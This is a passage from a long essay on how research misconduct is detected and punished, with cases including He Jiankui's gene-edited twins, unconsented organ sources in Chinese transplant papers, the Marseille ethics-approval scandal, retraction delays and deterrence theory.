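A researcher who has no power to fire a critic can sue for defamation. The best-known recent case concerns Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty. In 2021, the three behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada told Harvard they had concerns about the data in four of her papers. They published those concerns in June 2023, after Harvard had investigated. Harvard put Gino on unpaid leave. Gino, who denied any misconduct, sued the university and the three bloggers for $25 million that August.

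In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed Francesca Gino's defamation claims against Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers but let her breach-of-contract claim against the university proceed. American law strongly protects opinions based on disclosed facts, which helped the bloggers because they had shown readers the data and explained how they reached their conclusions. The result is encouraging for critics who publish their evidence, but the bloggers took more than a year to win. Supporters raised several hundred thousand dollars for their defence, and a less famous critic could not count on that.

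David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, defeated a defamation suit by Carlo Croce, a cancer researcher whose papers he had criticized. In *Science whistleblowers need better support*, Sanders writes that the most damaging part was that his university discouraged such work and failed to value it. Universities could fix some of this without a change in the law by paying to defend staff who are sued for criticizing research in good faith.

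Defamation suits are more dangerous where the law favours the person suing. In Britain the medical company NMT sued Peter Wilmshurst, a cardiologist who had helped run a trial of its heart device, after he criticized the trial in 2007. The case ended only when the company went into liquidation in 2011. Parliament has since required people suing for defamation to show serious harm and given special protection to peer-reviewed scientific statements. A whistleblower sued over a warning emailed to a hospital would need another defence, because the email isn't peer-reviewed.

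### Whether rewards invite weak claims

A reward offsets some of the burden of reporting, so witnesses in a volunteer's dilemma have less reason to leave reporting to others. The False Claims Act normally pays only the first person to sue, which makes the reward less certain but also gives witnesses a reason not to wait for a colleague to act.

Critics fear that large payments will attract people with poor evidence. A 5% chance of winning as much as David did is worth about $131,000 before legal expenses, which could tempt someone to sue over honest mistakes. The Act has some safeguards. The Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss a bad case, a court can order anyone who brings a clearly frivolous suit to pay the other side's legal fees, and the initial secrecy spares innocent scientists some publicity. Those scientists can still lose years to an investigation, and many failed suits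 are not weak enough to count as frivolous.

A bigger drawback for research is that the reward depends on the money recovered, not on the danger. A whistleblower could earn millions for reporting duplicated images in a heavily funded laboratory but nothing for reporting a privately funded experiment on embryos. The secrecy can also delay a warning to other scientists and patients. Thomas's case took about six years from filing to settlement. David had published his criticisms before he sued, so secrecy did less harm in his case, but this also makes his case weaker evidence that the reward uncovers fraud.

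The Act is therefore a reasonable way to recover grants obtained with false data, and its safeguards are probably strong enough for that purpose. Paying a fixed reward for reports of dangerous experiments would be harder to justify, because a false alarm could halt legitimate treatment and there would be no recovered money to fund the reward. For those reports, governments would do better to pay for a whistleblower's lawyer and replace lost wages while the case is decided. That would reduce the burden of reporting without giving anyone a reason to hope the accusation is true.

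## How journals detect rule-breaking, and why they detect it late

A journal editor can discover a breach without anyone risking a job to report it, because researchers must describe their work to publish it. Editors can also insist on answers, since they can refuse to publish the paper. But authors usually submit a paper after the experiment is over, too late for the editor to protect the participants.

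### What an editor can check

A paper about research on people normally names the ethics committee that approved the study and says that the participants consented. It often gives an approval number and, for a clinical trial, a registration number.

The registration number takes the least work to check. An editor can open the registry entry and compare the registration date with the date the first participant enrolled. An approval number is less informative, because an author can copy a genuine one from an unrelated study. To notice this, the editor has to get the approval document and compare its participants and procedures with those in the paper. If the document might be forged, the editor also has to ask the ethics committee. Some publishers make authors upload the document, but Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023), in *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, note that the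 practice is not widespread. They want editorial staff to do this checking, because the reviewers' job is to judge the science.

Consent is harder to check. An editor can ask for a blank consent form, but signed forms contain patients' names, and even a signature doesn't prove that the patient understood the risks. Reviewers can sometimes see that an image appears twice or that the results don't support the conclusions, but they are unlikely to catch someone who invents data carefully.

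### What an editor can do with a suspicion

Many journals follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. If an editor suspects an ethical problem in a submitted manuscript, COPE advises suspending the review and asking the authors for an explanation. If they don't give a satisfactory one, the editor contacts their employer and may then contact a regulator, such as the body that licenses doctors. The editor can retract a published paper or attach an expression of concern, a public notice that the journal has unresolved doubts about it.

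Editors have no power to inspect a laboratory, so they depend on replies from authors and employers. Asking the authors first is fair, since many apparent breaches have innocent explanations, but it also warns a guilty author. The employer may have its own reasons to protect the researcher, as Duke did with Anil Potti.

Confidentiality makes editors even more cautious. Editors and reviewers keep manuscripts private so that nobody can steal an unpublished idea. The medical journal editors who made trial registration a condition of publication allow an editor to break confidentiality when someone alleges fraud or dishonesty, as long as the editor tells the author. An editor may therefore ask a hospital whether it approved a study. A reviewer who doubts that the hospital approved it should normally tell the editor, which adds a step.

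The advice was also incomplete. When Frank and colleagues looked for guidance in 2023, they found that COPE's procedure for problems with ethics approval covered manuscripts under submission, but not a single approval number that appeared in many published papers. For criticism after publication, COPE referred people to each journal's own policy, and some journals don't belong to COPE.

### He Jiankui's manuscripts

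He Jiankui's team submitted a paper about the twins to *Nature* by about 19 November 2018, a week before the news broke. Two years earlier, *Nature* had promised extra ethical scrutiny for research that edited embryos, even in the laboratory. According to three people who spoke to MIT Technology Review, the journal at first decided that the paper was worth sending to reviewers. It cancelled the review on 26 November, after the births became public. One person who saw some of the correspondence said the editors did so because He's university had denied knowing about the work.

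Two days later his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, asked bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, whether it would take the manuscript quickly. The editors said they would need 48 hours and might refuse anything illegal or unethical, and Ferrell didn't reply.

*JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, had the paper by 3 December and, according to one source, had asked for it. The journal chose 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number. One of them, the Harvard geneticist George Church, questioned whether the hospital that approved the experiment was the one where it took place. He worried that publication could set a precedent for papers with inadequate approval. Church said that *JAMA* rejected the manuscript in January 2019, though MIT Technology Review heard that the journal might still be considering it in some form. The editor, Howard Bauchner,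 would not discuss a confidential submission.

The public learned what was in the manuscript only when someone leaked it. MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) printed excerpts with comments from four experts. The table compares some of the manuscript's claims with what a careful reader could have found.

| Claim in the manuscript | What a reader could have found |
|---|---|
| The team had registered the trial | The registry entry was only days old, although the pregnancy had begun months earlier |
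| The team had reproduced a natural mutation that protects against HIV | The team's own data showed different mutations, and only one of the two embryos had both copies of the gene edited |
| The editing had made the twins resistant to HIV | The team had not tested whether the new mutations gave any resistance |
| Tests on the embryos had found just one unwanted edit | The team had removed the cells it tested, so other cells grew into the twins and might have had other edits |
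| The twins were born in November | Nothing in the paper, since reporters established the October date later |

The version that reached the magazine also lacked a funding statement and an account of what each author did, both of which editors routinely ask for. The fertility doctors were not among the ten authors, so a reader couldn't tell whether the doctors had known that the embryos were edited. A reader also couldn't have learned about a 22 November email in which He Jiankui thanked Craig Mello for suggestions on one paragraph and promised not to tell people that Mello knew of the project. Mello's spokesman says Mello never advised He on writing the paper.

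*Nature*'s editors could therefore have found serious problems within a day, starting with the registration date. If they had then asked the university or the hospital, they might have exposed the experiment before journalists did. But the twins had already been born and the second pregnancy had begun, so even a quick editor could have prevented only further pregnancies. *Nature* later published an unsigned editorial about who could have stopped He by raising the alarm. The journal itself could not have, because researchers submit a paper only after they have done the experiment.

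### Transplant papers that did not mention the donors

Outsiders can sometimes detect breaches by examining many published papers as a group. Rogers, Robertson and colleagues did this for research on organ transplants in China in *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (2019). Chinese hospitals had for years taken organs from executed prisoners, who cannot consent freely. International standards forbid journals from publishing research that uses such organs.

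The team collected 445 English-language papers, published between January 2000 and April 2017, about people who had received hearts, livers or lungs in China. Together the papers covered 85,477 transplants. They checked each paper for statements that the organs had not come from executed prisoners, that the donors had consented, and that an ethics committee had approved the study. In 412 papers (92.5%) the authors did not say whether prisoners were the source. In 439 (99%) they did not report that donors had consented. Yet in 324 (73%) they reported ethics approval.

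Approval was so common partly because a committee could approve a study of the recipients without considering the donors. The journal *PLOS ONE* encountered this problem when it asked about a paper on hepatitis C after liver transplants. According to its *Retraction* (2019), the first author replied that the authors had nothing to do with organ donation and had studied only recipients. They sent an approval document, but it was dated after recruitment began.

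A missing consent statement doesn't prove that the donors were prisoners, since authors can forget to include one. But other evidence makes many of the papers hard to defend. In 19 of them, authors reported that volunteers had donated 2,688 organs transplanted before 2010, the year China began a pilot programme for voluntary donation after death. Der Spiegel's *Nutzt China weiterhin Organe von Hingerichteten?* puts the number of voluntary donors in that period at about 120, far too few to supply that many organs.

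Editors sometimes uncovered rule-breaking just by asking. In *Retraction* (2019), *PLOS ONE*'s notice about a study of liver cancer patients, the editors report that the authors told them most of the organs transplanted at their centre between 2004 and 2008 came from executed prisoners. If the editors had asked before publication, they would have had grounds to refuse the paper.

Written policies had not been enough to keep such research out of journals. Rogers and Robertson wrote in The Medical Republic's *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?* that two of the journals in their sample, *Transplantation* and the *American Journal of Transplantation*, explicitly banned it. The editors Caplan, Rockman and Turka set a stricter rule for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, which would consider transplant papers only if the authors substantiated the donors' consent. Under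 that rule, an editor can reject a paper that gives no evidence of consent without having to investigate a Chinese hospital.

Rogers chairs the advisory committee of a group that campaigns against transplant abuse in China, and Robertson has done voluntary work for it, but readers can check the counts against the published papers. In *Execution by organ procurement*, Robertson and Lavee (2022) later used a computer to search Chinese-language papers and identified 71 in which surgeons had removed organs from people who could not properly have been declared dead. The surgeons had described the procedures themselves, apparently without expecting anyone to object.

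### One approval number in 258 papers

IHU Méditerranée Infection in Marseille became famous in 2020, when its head, Didier Raoult, promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Frank and colleagues noticed that the same ethics approval numbers kept appearing in the institute's papers. They searched Google Scholar for one, 09-022, and found it in 248 papers published over 12 years.

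Researchers may legitimately write several papers under one approval, so the repetition was only a reason to look further. The papers described samples of stool, urine, vaginal fluid and surgical tissue. Participants, including children and healthy volunteers, lived in countries as far apart as France, Niger and Saudi Arabia. It was hard to imagine one study covering them all. The team extended its search to the institute's other work and listed 456 papers with possible ethical or legal problems.

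The team wrote to the 85 journals concerned, and 19 replied. One journal, *New Microbes and New Infections*, had published 135 of the papers. Many members of the institute sat on its editorial board, so the same people were authors and editors, even though an editor's independence matters as much as an ethics committee's.

The team still lacked the approval documents. In France, anyone can ask a public institution for its administrative records and appeal to a national commission if it doesn't answer. The team used appeals, requests to the institute's new leadership and documents the medicines agency had put online to obtain 23 of the 68 approvals the authors had cited. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications* (Frank, Bik and colleagues, 2026) compares these approvals with the published studies.

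Approval 09-022 allowed researchers to grow bacteria from stool samples that a hospital laboratory already had. It did not allow them to collect new samples for research. By 2026 the approval number had appeared in 258 papers, and at least 235 of these described work the approval did not cover. Two of the papers were submitted to journals after the French press had reported the problem.

The new investigation began with 2,674 publications, of which 1,807 involved research on people. The team found apparent breaches in 871, then accepted editors' explanations for 18, leaving 853. In 343 of these the authors mentioned no ethics approval at all, and in 194 they described research abroad without mentioning local approval. The team could compare 374 papers with the approvals they cited, and by its main count at least 304 (81%) didn't match. Elsewhere the article gives 283, which would be about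 76%.

These judgments come from committed critics, who checked many of the papers only once. But they used the milder verdict whenever two assessments disagreed, and official bodies have supported much of what they found. A report for Aix-Marseille University found fault with all eight papers it examined. Government inspectors found that the institute's ethics committee consisted of people close to the institute or interested in its research. The committee based its decisions on a form that did not include the study protocol. French law requires approval from an independent regional committee for research that goes beyond ordinary care, so the institute's own committee could not have authorized many of the studies anyway.

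University officials were less helpful to journals. One told the editors of a PLOS journal that collecting lice from people's bodies wasn't research on people. An ethics committee at the university examined 269 of the papers and found possible problems in two, although Frank and colleagues count 11 retractions among the 269.

By 12 April 2026 journals had retracted 64 papers and issued expressions of concern about 270. Authorities also acted on some of the research. In 2022 the French medicines agency stopped a study in which researchers took rectal and vaginal swabs from the institute's students. The original ethics opinion had required approval from an independent committee, but the copy the institute supplied lacked that condition. The agency also filed a complaint about an illegal clinical trial, and the government began legal action that September. Most of the papers have so far led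 to either a journal notice or no consequence at all.

### How long retraction takes

The institute's best-known paper on hydroxychloroquine appeared in March 2020, and other papers have cited it more than 6,000 times. The journal retracted it over its methods and ethics in 2024, after doctors around the world had already decided whether to use the drug.

Retractions of the transplant papers have taken longer. Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025) counted 44 retractions among the 445 papers by October 2025, or about 10%. At least 17 others still had expressions of concern from 2019 or 2020. More retractions followed in 2026. *Transplant International* retracted a paper on liver transplants in Guangzhou after the authors and their hospital ignored several requests for information about the donors (*Retraction*, 2026).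 A brief notice in *Medicine*, *Liver transplantation versus surgical resection for HCC meeting the Milan criteria* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives insufficient evidence about the donors as the reason. In a third case, the editors could not verify the ethics approval for a study of liver cancer and also found duplicated graphs (*RETRACTION*).

| Paper | Published | Retracted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
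| Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, Marseille | March 2020 | 2024 | About four years |
| Liver transplants compared with surgery for cancer | December 2016 | August 2026 | Nearly ten years |
| Liver transplants in Guangzhou | 2015 | July 2026 | 11 years |
| Genetic markers of returning liver cancer | 2012 | August 2026 | About 14 years |

Four cases are too few to show a typical delay. Even a large sample of retracted papers would make journals look faster than they are, because it would leave out papers that they should have retracted but haven't. In the transplant study, 401 of the 445 papers were still unretracted in October 2025, though some of them may not warrant retraction.

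Much of the delay came after detection. *Transplant International* wrote in 2026 that it had only recently heard about its paper, although Rogers and colleagues had listed it publicly in February 2019. They had called for retractions but had not followed up with any of the journals. Retraction Watch reports that a volunteer from the campaign group later emailed every journal on the list, which Rogers thinks may explain why retractions rose in 2025. The public list had less effect than the emails, probably because no editor felt responsible for looking at it.

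Even an editor who hears of a problem can take years to act. The campaigners contacted the publisher Elsevier in August 2023, and one of its journals retracted eight transplant papers in October 2025. The authors had never answered. Elsevier also appointed an independent adviser on the Marseille papers in 2023 and then issued expressions of concern about 170 of them, but its investigation was still continuing in 2026.

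Journals have to be careful, because a retraction can damage an innocent co-author and some authors sue. But if the authors have not produced an approval document within, say, 90 days, the journal could publish an expression of concern and continue investigating. This would warn readers early without declaring anyone guilty. A large number of papers can also prolong a case. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that journals were still retracting papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, more than a decade after his case began.

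### Security review of dangerous biology

Some journals also check whether a biology paper could help someone cause harm, for example by making a virus more contagious. In 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, the editors of several leading journals agreed to look for such papers and to change or refuse them if the danger outweighed the benefit. The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity the following year.

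Reviewers have recommended withholding very little. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and supported publication. It first asked journals to leave out important details in December 2011, from two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Two laboratories had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. After seeing revised versions in March 2012, the board supported publishing both, though it was divided over one. *Nature* published one paper in May and *Science* the other in June.

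In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Canadian researchers who had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail order. A private company had supported the work. The journal's committee on dangerous research had reviewed the paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The small number of objections could mean that few papers are dangerous, or that reviewers without security training don't recognize the dangerous ones. Either way, the review came too late to affect the experiments. The altered flu viruses and the horsepox virus already existed when the papers reached the journals, so the editors could decide only how much to publish about them. The researchers hadn't hidden anything or broken a clear rule. Someone making a virus to hurt people probably wouldn't submit a paper about it.

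### Whether refusing publication deters anyone

Supporters of refusing publication argue that scientists want credit, so journals can discourage unethical experiments by withholding it. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor in Oregon, told MIT Technology Review that publication in a leading journal brings "notoriety and publicity". Sharif (2021) argued in *Why journals should stop publishing transplantation research from China* that journals should refuse all such research to avoid possible complicity in crimes against humanity. A blanket refusal would also punish Chinese surgeons who use only volunteers' organs, unless journals let them prove it.

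The threat does influence researchers, since it led He Jiankui to register his trial. But it didn't stop him from creating the babies. He evidently expected a leading journal to accept the paper, and *Nature*'s first response suggests that this wasn't absurd.

For less spectacular breaches, the threat of retraction is weak because journals so rarely carry it out. About 10% of the transplant papers had been retracted by late 2025. If a retraction harms an author twice as much as the paper helped, a 10% chance of retraction makes the expected harm only a fifth of the benefit (0.1 × 2 = 0.2). The harm also comes years later, perhaps after a promotion. Authors rejected by one journal can also try another, and most of those whom *The BMJ* rejected for late registration published elsewhere.

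Refusing to publish also does harm when the experiment has produced information about safety. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist who saw He Jiankui's manuscript before the news broke, argues this in MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019). Musunuru found clear signs of mosaicism in both embryos and in one twin's placenta, which He Jiankui had not acknowledged. The twins might therefore have no protection from HIV in some cells, and harmful edits in others. Musunuru argued that the Russian authorities needed this evidence to judge Denis Rebrikov's plans, and that the international committees then writing rules for heritable editing needed it too.

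MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what should happen to the manuscript. All of them wanted to read it but opposed publishing it in a scholarly journal. A regulator or scientific academy could satisfy both wishes by releasing the data with a critical commentary, after removing anything that might identify the children. The researcher would get no publication to list on his CV, though he might still get some of the fame.

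Retracting a paper conceals less than refusing to publish it, because the journal can leave a retracted paper online with a clear warning. Urban Wiesing, a medical ethicist at Tübingen, told Der Spiegel that knowledge can't be fully taken back once it is public. He saw a dilemma in withdrawing the transplant papers, since their results might help patients. A marked retraction reduces this problem because surgeons can still read the results and decide how far to trust them.

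None of these sanctions affects someone who doesn't want to publish. A clinic that sells an unproven treatment earns money from patients, and William Halford's secret herpes injections needed only willing participants. If journals become stricter, a few researchers may also keep their work private, and outsiders would then lose the kind of evidence that Rogers, Frank and their colleagues used.

### Ethics review at AI conferences

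AI researchers publish many of their most important papers at conferences instead of in journals. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors to discuss the broader effects of their work and introduced an ethics review. If a technical reviewer flags a paper, people with relevant expertise examine it and advise the organizers, who can accept it, ask for changes or reject it. Typical concerns include whether people agreed to the use of their data and whether a system could help someone spy on others.

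In the first year the organizers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. As with dangerous biology, that figure can't show how many problems the reviewers missed. A reviewer sees a few pages about a dataset or a model and may have no way to find out where the data came from. Many AI studies also have no human participants in the legal sense, so there may be no ethics committee decision to check.

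The review can improve papers even when nobody rejects them. Authors who have to explain how people consented to the use of their photographs may remove some photographs from the dataset, or stop distributing it. But they have usually trained the model by then, and a conference can't make them delete the model.

The larger gap is work that never reaches a conference. Companies develop the most capable AI systems, and they don't need an academic paper to sell them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a technical report without stating the model's size, how it had assembled the training data or how much computation it had used. OpenAI published the report itself, so no conference reviewer could require those details. Companies also run many experiments that they never describe in public. If one of those experiments broke a rule, a conference would have no paper to review, and the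 first people able to object would be the company's own staff.

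## What institutions and states do to researchers who are caught

Penalties affect detection as well as conduct. A heavy enough penalty may deter a researcher from starting a forbidden experiment. But it can also make colleagues and employers less willing to report one, because they too have to live with the consequences of a report.

### When punishment deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people weigh what they would gain from an offence against the punishment they risk. In the simplest version, p is the probability of punishment, S is its severity and G is the gain, with S and G measured in the same units. Punishment deters the offence when:

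p × S > G

To deter a researcher, a penalty must be more than ten times the gain if the chance of punishment is 10%, and more than twice the gain if the chance is 50%. If the authorities also take the gain away, for example by retracting the paper that made the researcher famous, the condition becomes p × (S + G) > G, where p is the chance of punishment, S is the extra penalty and G is the gain. At 10%, the extra penalty must then exceed nine times the gain. Some gains are too large for this to work. If an experiment would be worth ten good years of a career, a 10% chance of punishment requires a penalty worth more than a hundred such years.

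In the formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the severity, but research on ordinary crime suggests that probability matters more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that a higher chance of being caught deters crime better than a longer sentence does. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated a Hawaiian programme that jailed drug offenders on probation briefly but promptly for each violation, and found that participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. But Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the same approach in four other American places and found no overall effect on new arrests.

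Becker's formula may suit scientists better than drug offenders on probation, because scientists probably plan further ahead. This may be especially true of the "calculating" academics whom Times Higher Education described.

Deterrence also depends on what the researcher expects. He Jiankui hired a publicist and planned to announce his experiment, so he must have expected the authorities to find out, but he apparently did not expect to go to prison. A law that named the offence and its penalty might have deterred him, but better detection would have done little.

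### The usual penalties

| Sanction | Who imposes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The employer | Familiar in serious cases, but the United States has no national count |
| Loss of federal research money, or supervision | HHS, usually after a finding by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) | Two ORI findings in 2025, compared with about ten in a usual year |
| Disqualification from testing new drugs | The FDA | Rare |
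| Loss of a medical licence | A medical board or council | Rare for misconduct in research |
| Prison | A criminal court | Very rare |

Federal funding penalties vary widely. In a settlement described in ORI's *Case Summary*, a researcher accepted three years of supervision from May 2024 without admitting misconduct, and could continue federally funded work once ORI approved a supervision plan. In 2026, the government barred the physical chemist Ariel Fernandez, who denies misconduct, from federal research funding for 15 years.

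The FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks its rules or submits false information. Medical councils can discipline any doctor, though slowly. Britain's General Medical Council struck off Andrew Wakefield in 2010, 12 years after he published a paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It did so partly because he had put children through invasive tests without ethics approval. Medical councils could not strike off He Jiankui, because he was a biophysicist without a medical licence.

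Criminal courts usually get involved when a researcher has taken money dishonestly or injured a patient, as in Paolo Macchiarini's case. Dong-Pyou Han of Iowa State University added human blood components to rabbit blood to make an HIV vaccine appear to work, and his team received about $19 million in federal grants. ORI barred him from federal funding for three years. Prosecutors charged him only after a senator complained that the ban was too light, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to 57 months in prison for making false statements. Both penalties were for the same fraud, so a researcher would have had little basis for estimating S in advance.

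### He Jiankui's dismissal and trial

On 21 January 2019, eight weeks after the news broke, provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui had broken national rules against editing genes for reproduction. His university announced his dismissal the same day, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*.

On 30 December a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. All three pleaded guilty, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, who, according to the team's manuscript, had injected the embryos, received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou, the embryologist named as the applicant in the clinical trial's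 registry entry, received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan.

The court found that the team had fabricated the ethics certificate, which supports the hospital's suspicion of forgery. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, the court also found that He had deceived doctors into transferring embryos they did not know were edited. Outsiders can't check the evidence, because the court heard the case in private to protect the people involved.

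In an article excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists*, Chinese bioethicists argued that the public had a right to know more. They also saw a weakness in the verdict, because a licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing might have been hard to convict. The men's crime was practising medicine without a licence. The court also condemned them for using an unproven technique and violating research ethics, but those acts broke administrative rules, not civil or criminal law.

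The health ministry banned the three men for life from working with human reproductive technology, and the science ministry banned them from applying for research funding. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* noted just after the verdict that they were the only ones of the manuscript's ten authors to have been penalized. Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, called the punishments "definitely a deterrent" in China. He also worried that the scandal might make it harder to get approval for gene editing that patients could not pass on to their children.

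Wei's view is plausible, but nobody can count the experiments that the prison sentence prevented. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, told the Financial Times (*Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026) that "hundreds, if not thousands" of scientists could have done what He Jiankui did if they had had the money and been foolish enough. Most of those scientists presumably never wanted to do it.

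### He Jiankui's return to research

He Jiankui left prison in 2022. In February 2023 Hong Kong gave him a visa meant for talented professionals, then revoked it (Gordon, *Hong Kong revokes the Top Talent visa granted to the Chinese scientist*, 2023). That June a reporter found him in a mostly empty shared office outside Beijing (Michigan Public, *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again*, 2023). By April 2024 he had reopened a laboratory. He said he would use discarded human embryos, follow the rules and create no more babies (Genetic Literacy Project, *Challenging bioethical taboos*, 2024).

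His position in 2026 is ambiguous. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times interview from January, reports that he can't travel abroad because the authorities have taken his passport. He works in a Beijing laboratory on Alzheimer's disease and an inherited muscle disease, and says he experiments only on mice. A sponsor he won't name provides a spacious flat and a bodyguard. He says a government-funded medical academy in Shenzhen has offered him a job. In *Baby Maker*, a WIRED profile, Mullin (2026) reports that he hopes to modify human embryos again.

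Wei had thought it unlikely that any Chinese university or institute would employ He as a researcher again. If the Shenzhen offer is genuine, that prediction was too confident. Scientists considering a similar experiment will notice the flat, the laboratory and the interviews as well as the three years in prison. For someone who wants fame above all, the punishment did not cancel all of the gain.

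### Stanford, Rice and the other confidants

Stanford asked a faculty member and an outside investigator to review its researchers' dealings with He Jiankui. In April 2019 it cleared Stephen Quake, William Hurlbut and Matthew Porteus. *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* says that they had not taken part in the embryo project and had no research, financial or organizational ties to it. The reviewers found that Stanford researchers had told He of their serious concerns and, when he went ahead, had urged him to obtain consent and ethics approval and to publish in a peer-reviewed journal.

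Stanford's statement clears the three faculty members of participating in the experiment but does not address whether they should have reported it or checked the approval He Jiankui claimed to have. It mentions no duty to warn anyone in China. According to Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*, Greely thought they had done nothing wrong but added, "I do wish each had done something more." Greely also wished that science had set up a framework to encourage them.

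Rice University told CNN (2018) that it had known nothing about the CRISPR babies project and had begun "a full investigation" of Michael Deem's involvement. Two months later, in STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project*, Greely said that Deem's being listed as the manuscript's last author was strong evidence that he had participated significantly. *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020), in the student newspaper The Rice Thresher, found no public update more than a year after the investigation began. Deem has since left Rice, and the university is not known to have published any findings.

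Universities have reasons to keep personnel matters private, especially if an inquiry clears someone. But the silence in this case keeps other scientists from learning whether an American professor can break his university's rules by helping with a forbidden experiment abroad. It also leaves Deem without a public verdict, which is unfair to him if he did nothing wrong.

No institution is known to have punished Craig Mello, Bill Efcavitch, Mark DeWitt or any other confidant for staying silent, so a scientist who hears a similar secret today has little reason to expect a penalty for keeping it.

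### New Chinese rules

*The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) explains that before 2018 China controlled gene editing mainly through administrative rules and ethical guidelines. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones carry three to seven years.

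The maximum sentence for the new offence is lower than the ten years that Chinese legal scholars had thought possible for He Jiankui, but the offence covers licensed doctors. The crime begins with implantation, so if someone reports a planned pregnancy before then, officials would have to rely on other rules to stop the work. National ethical guidelines published in 2024 also rule out clinical use of heritable editing.

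The government published draft regulations on risky new biomedical techniques in February 2019, but the final ones took effect only in May 2026. They restrict trials to top-tier hospitals and raise the penalties for violations, according to the Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death*. Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* (2026), a Russian account of the New York Times interview, says the rules forbid altering DNA in human reproductive cells but also put research on implanting manipulated embryos under the health department's control. He Jiankui, who has an obvious interest in doing so, reads this as a sign that China is opening up, but the criminal offence still stands.

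### The undisclosed death in Shanghai

A recent case shows that written penalties matter little if nobody outside the institution learns of a breach. In March 2025, a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder received an experimental, non-heritable gene-editing treatment at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. She died a week later. Two days after that, the hospital's ethics committee concluded that a complication of the therapy had killed her, and it stopped the study.

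CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that the hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority and that the lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, faced no public sanction. In February 2026, Qiu's team published its preparatory research in *Nature* without mentioning the girl. *Science* and Retraction Watch made her death public that July in an investigation that drew on official documents and her parents' accounts. *Nature* and university officials then opened inquiries, according to Retraction Watch's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026), which also reports that the paper and the trial records omitted the family's payments.

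On 13 November, less than four months after the story appeared, the Shanghai authorities announced much heavier penalties. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* reports that Qiu and the paper's first author, surnamed Yang, lost their jobs and are barred from government science projects for five years. The leader of the clinical study lost his post as head of the hospital's research department and was demoted two grades. The authorities also penalized hospital officials responsible for ethics review and oversight. Investigators found no invented data, but they did find that Qiu's team had not promptly passed on a worrying safety report on monkeys, that the ethics committee had approved the study without enough safety evidence, and that researchers had accepted money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan from the family.

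The local authority may not have known about the gifts or the monkeys when it imposed the first fine, but it knew, or could easily have learned, that a child had died in an experiment. The response changed because of publicity, which the hospital had been able to avoid for almost 16 months. Several researchers told the science writer Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose such harm (*What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, 2026). The founder of a patient group told her of other unreported deaths, but would speak only anonymously because she feared political repercussions.

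### The American order on dangerous pathogen research

The United States has threatened whole institutions with the loss of their funding. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for example by helping a virus spread more easily. The order ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and required agencies to suspend it in the United States until the White House had written a new policy.

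A grant recipient who breaks the terms can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also attribute a researcher's violation to their employer.

The order calls for federally funded institutions to report their dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work as far as the law allows, and for some of this information to be public. This resembles a registry more than a reporting channel for worried employees, and the order adds no new protection for whistleblowers. But it makes compliance material to federal payments under the False Claims Act, so an employee who knew that a university had falsely certified its compliance could try to sue and claim a share of any money recovered.

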